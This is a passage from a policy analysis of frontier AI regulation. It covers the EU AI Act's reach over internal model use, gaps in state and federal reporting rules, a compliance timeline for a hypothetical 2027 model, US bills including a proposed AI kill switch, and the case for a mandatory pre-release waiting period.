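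A model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with one already assessed faces lighter requirements, including an exemption from outside evaluation of the risk in question. To qualify, it must score at most negligibly higher than the earlier model on relevant quick tests and have no known change that would raise the risk. This could reduce repeated work for evaluators. The exemption would be hard to apply to GPT-6.2 Astra in cybersecurity, because OpenAI found that model more capable than its predecessor.

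The Commission has had enforcement powers over these models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, require the provider to reduce a risk, and restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models do not routinely need approval before launch, so the Commission influences releases mainly through the threat of acting afterwards.

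### Whether the AI Act covers internal use

Pistillo calls it an open question whether the Act covers internal use. The argument that it does begins with AI systems, meaning a model together with the software that makes it usable. The Act applies to providers that put AI systems into service in the EU, and it defines that phrase to include supplying a system for the provider's "own use". Pistillo also examines two routes that could matter to an American company. One applies to organisations that use AI systems and are established or located in the EU, and the other applies when people in the EU use a system's output.

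The argument is harder to make for a model by itself, because the article on scope mentions general-purpose models only when a provider places them on the market. Kwon and Casper rely on Recital 97, part of the Act's introductory text, under which a model counts as placed on the market once its provider builds it into a system and puts the system into service. Most internal deployments would qualify, because staff rarely use a model without tools and connections to company data.

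Recital 97 also contains an exception for purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights, but it states that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. This supports the case for covering frontier models, though recitals guide the interpretation of a law and don't create duties on their own.

A company could also point to two exclusions in the Act. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a product is on the market or in service. Kwon and Casper think this may not exempt internal deployment, because the exclusion covers work done before any deployment, internal or external. Article 2(6) excludes systems made and used solely for scientific research and development. Kwon and Casper argue that using a model to speed up the development of commercial products shouldn't qualify.

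Their reading is persuasive for a model that employees across a company use to write production code. It is less certain for an unfinished checkpoint that a few researchers are trying, since that is much closer to ordinary testing. Even on the broad reading, the Commission would learn little about a model that stayed internal. It would receive the company's high-level safety framework and reports of serious incidents, but not necessarily the detailed Model Report, which is due when a model goes on the market.

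### Three gaps in the coverage of internal use

The first gap Kwon and Casper identify concerns scope. California and New York require a developer to review its risk assessments before using a model "extensively" in-house, but neither defines the word. It could refer to how many people use the model, how long they use it or how much the company relies on the results. A developer can therefore adopt a model gradually without reaching a clear point at which the review is due.

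The second gap is that compliance checks happen at fixed points while internal models keep changing. In Kwon and Casper's example, a company assesses a system in January and spends February training it further and connecting it to new tools. By March the system may be much more capable, but the company doesn't have to disclose anything if it classed each change as immaterial. An assessed system can also split into several variants. The EU's rules improve on this because changes can trigger them as well as dates, but the company still judges whether a change is material.

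The third gap is in what regulators can find out about internal models. Outside users, researchers and reporters can notice problems in a public model without the company's help, but they don't have access to an internal one. The quarterly reports to California and New York are summaries without the underlying test data, and neither state can independently verify them. New York's register identifies developers but not the models they run.

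A Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, shows how hard this gap is to close. It would let the Energy Department demand code, training data and model weights, but officials would first have to know which company to ask. The bill would also bar developers from deploying a model unless they comply, but it defines deployment as release outside the developer's custody. A company that kept its model in-house could therefore break the duty to participate for years without anyone noticing.

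Kwon and Casper discuss several remedies without endorsing one. Rules could apply once a company relies on a system's work or the system gains access to sensitive infrastructure. This would address the risk directly but depend on honest reporting. Regulators could instead limit the total computing power used to run a model before review, which would be easier to verify but would cover some harmless systems and miss some dangerous ones. They could also require a continuous log of changes to each system. This seems the most useful starting point for an assessor, because the log would record when internal use began and which version was in use on any date.

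### One model under all the rules

Suppose a large American developer trains a new flagship model in 2027. It has customers in California, New York and the EU, and it has signed the Code of Practice. Its staff start using the model on day 0. Trusted business partners get it on day 42, the public gets it on day 55, and a point release follows on day 97. The company submitted its most recent quarterly summaries ten days before day 0.

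| Day | Event | Consequence under the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Before 0 | The company learns that training will pass 10^25 operations | It must notify the Commission within two weeks |
| 0 | Staff begin using the model | State law requires a review first only if the use is "extensive" |
| 12 | – | Federal access must begin if the government is to have 30 days |
| 14 | – | A four-week evaluation must begin if it is to finish before partners get the model |
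| 42 | Partners get access | State reports are due; the EU report is also due if the model is now on the EU market |
| 55 | General availability | The EU report is due at the latest, or an interim one with the full version by about day 76 |
| 60 | A serious security breach that counts as an incident everywhere | Reports are due in New York by day 63, under the EU Code by day 65 and in California by day 75 |
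| 81 | – | The next quarterly summaries are due |
| 97 | Point release | State and EU duties depend on how much the developer thinks has changed |

The government would have to start its review by day 12 to use its full 30 days, and officials would need to have classified the model as covered by then. They would see a version a month older than the one partners received.

The first quarterly summaries to cover this model's internal use would arrive 26 days after the model went on sale to the public. With different reporting dates, they might have arrived before then.

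If the point release also went to partners for 13 days, with 30 days of government access before that, the government would need to receive it on day 54, one day before the original model went on general sale. If the company skipped the partner stage, it would be unclear which date to count back from under the order. In California and New York, the company would use its own published criteria to decide whether the point release was a substantial modification. Under EU guidelines, later training by the same provider on the same base model generally counts as part of the same model's life, so a point release may need an updated report instead of a new notification.

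The British government could test the model at any stage if the company agreed. China's filing rules would apply only if the company offered the model to the public there.

If the company had decided on day 41 to keep the model for itself, most of the later duties would not apply. It would still have to file the quarterly summaries and any incident reports, and it would already have notified the Commission. But it would not have to publish a report on the model, and the federal order would set no date for granting access.

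### Bills before Congress

Congress has not passed a law on frontier model releases, but Democrats take control of both chambers in January. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the FRONTIER Act, which would require model cards, independent audits and incident reports, with duties that vary by developer size. The act would cover companies that use more than 10^26 operations to train a model, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

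The original bill would have barred states from adding their own duties in three areas, including audits and incident reporting. On 19 November, Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors, published an outline of a new version that would let stricter state laws remain in force. According to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the new version would also require disclosure and audits for AI systems that help build their successors. That would address internal use more directly than the federal order does.

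The AI Kill Switch Act would go further by letting the Homeland Security Department order a slowdown or shutdown. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. The bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year.

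The revenue test could exclude the newest models. A flagship model released this month had no revenue last year, so unless the law treats a whole product line as one system, a model might have several successors before it met the test. The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems offered to third parties. The Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI had disclosed two days before Lieu introduced the bill, began during a test and involved an unreleased model.

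### Should governments require a waiting period?

A mandatory waiting period would give outsiders time to check models before release, which they now get only when a developer agrees. For example, AISI never verified the final repair to GPT-5.5's safeguards. If every company had to wait, none would lose customers to a rival by allowing such a check. The rule would be especially valuable for downloadable models, because developers cannot recall them after release.

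Other industries offer precedents. Kwon and Casper note that American drug companies submit trial plans and results before a medicine goes on sale, and that nuclear regulators keep inspectors at power plants. The Associated Press report in El Comercio compares AI with cars, which government researchers crash-test before publishing the results. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that people shouldn't have to rely on faith in institutions to accept AI's high-stakes outputs. A waiting period would serve that aim only if the evidence gathered during it became public or reached an independent body.

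A published rule could also make government action more predictable than it was in June. With a fixed review period and written criteria, Anthropic and OpenAI would have known what to expect, though the fixed period might also have delayed models that raised no concern.

The main objection is that waiting would slow American companies while foreign rivals carried on. That harm is real but easy to exaggerate. A 30-day wait would make each model 30 days late, but if the developer worked on the next one in the meantime, its flagships would still arrive 57 days apart. The best score on Epoch AI's index has been rising by 14 points a year, so a month's delay would leave the public a little over one point behind. Some customers would be hurt more than average, particularly defenders waiting for a model that finds security flaws.

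A waiting period before release could also increase the risks from internal use. The company would keep using the model during the wait, which would lengthen the period when outsiders get the least information under the rules. A long enough delay might lead a developer to keep its best research model in-house permanently. A rule that applied from the start of extensive internal use would avoid some of these problems, but regulators would first have to define "extensive" and find out which models exist.

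The government may also have too few testers. CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Spread over the 14 models that OpenAI and Anthropic released in 2026, that would be about $700,000 each, with nothing left for other developers or other work. A company could wait the full 30 days and still get no useful test. If a White House office could influence the results, officials might also delay a company's release for political reasons.

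These objections apply most strongly to a long wait for every release. A short review period for models that cross a published danger threshold would avoid many of these problems, particularly if it ended automatically unless officials gave written reasons for extending it. Urgent safety fixes would need to be exempt and tested after release. The review period should start only when testers receive a working version with the access they need.
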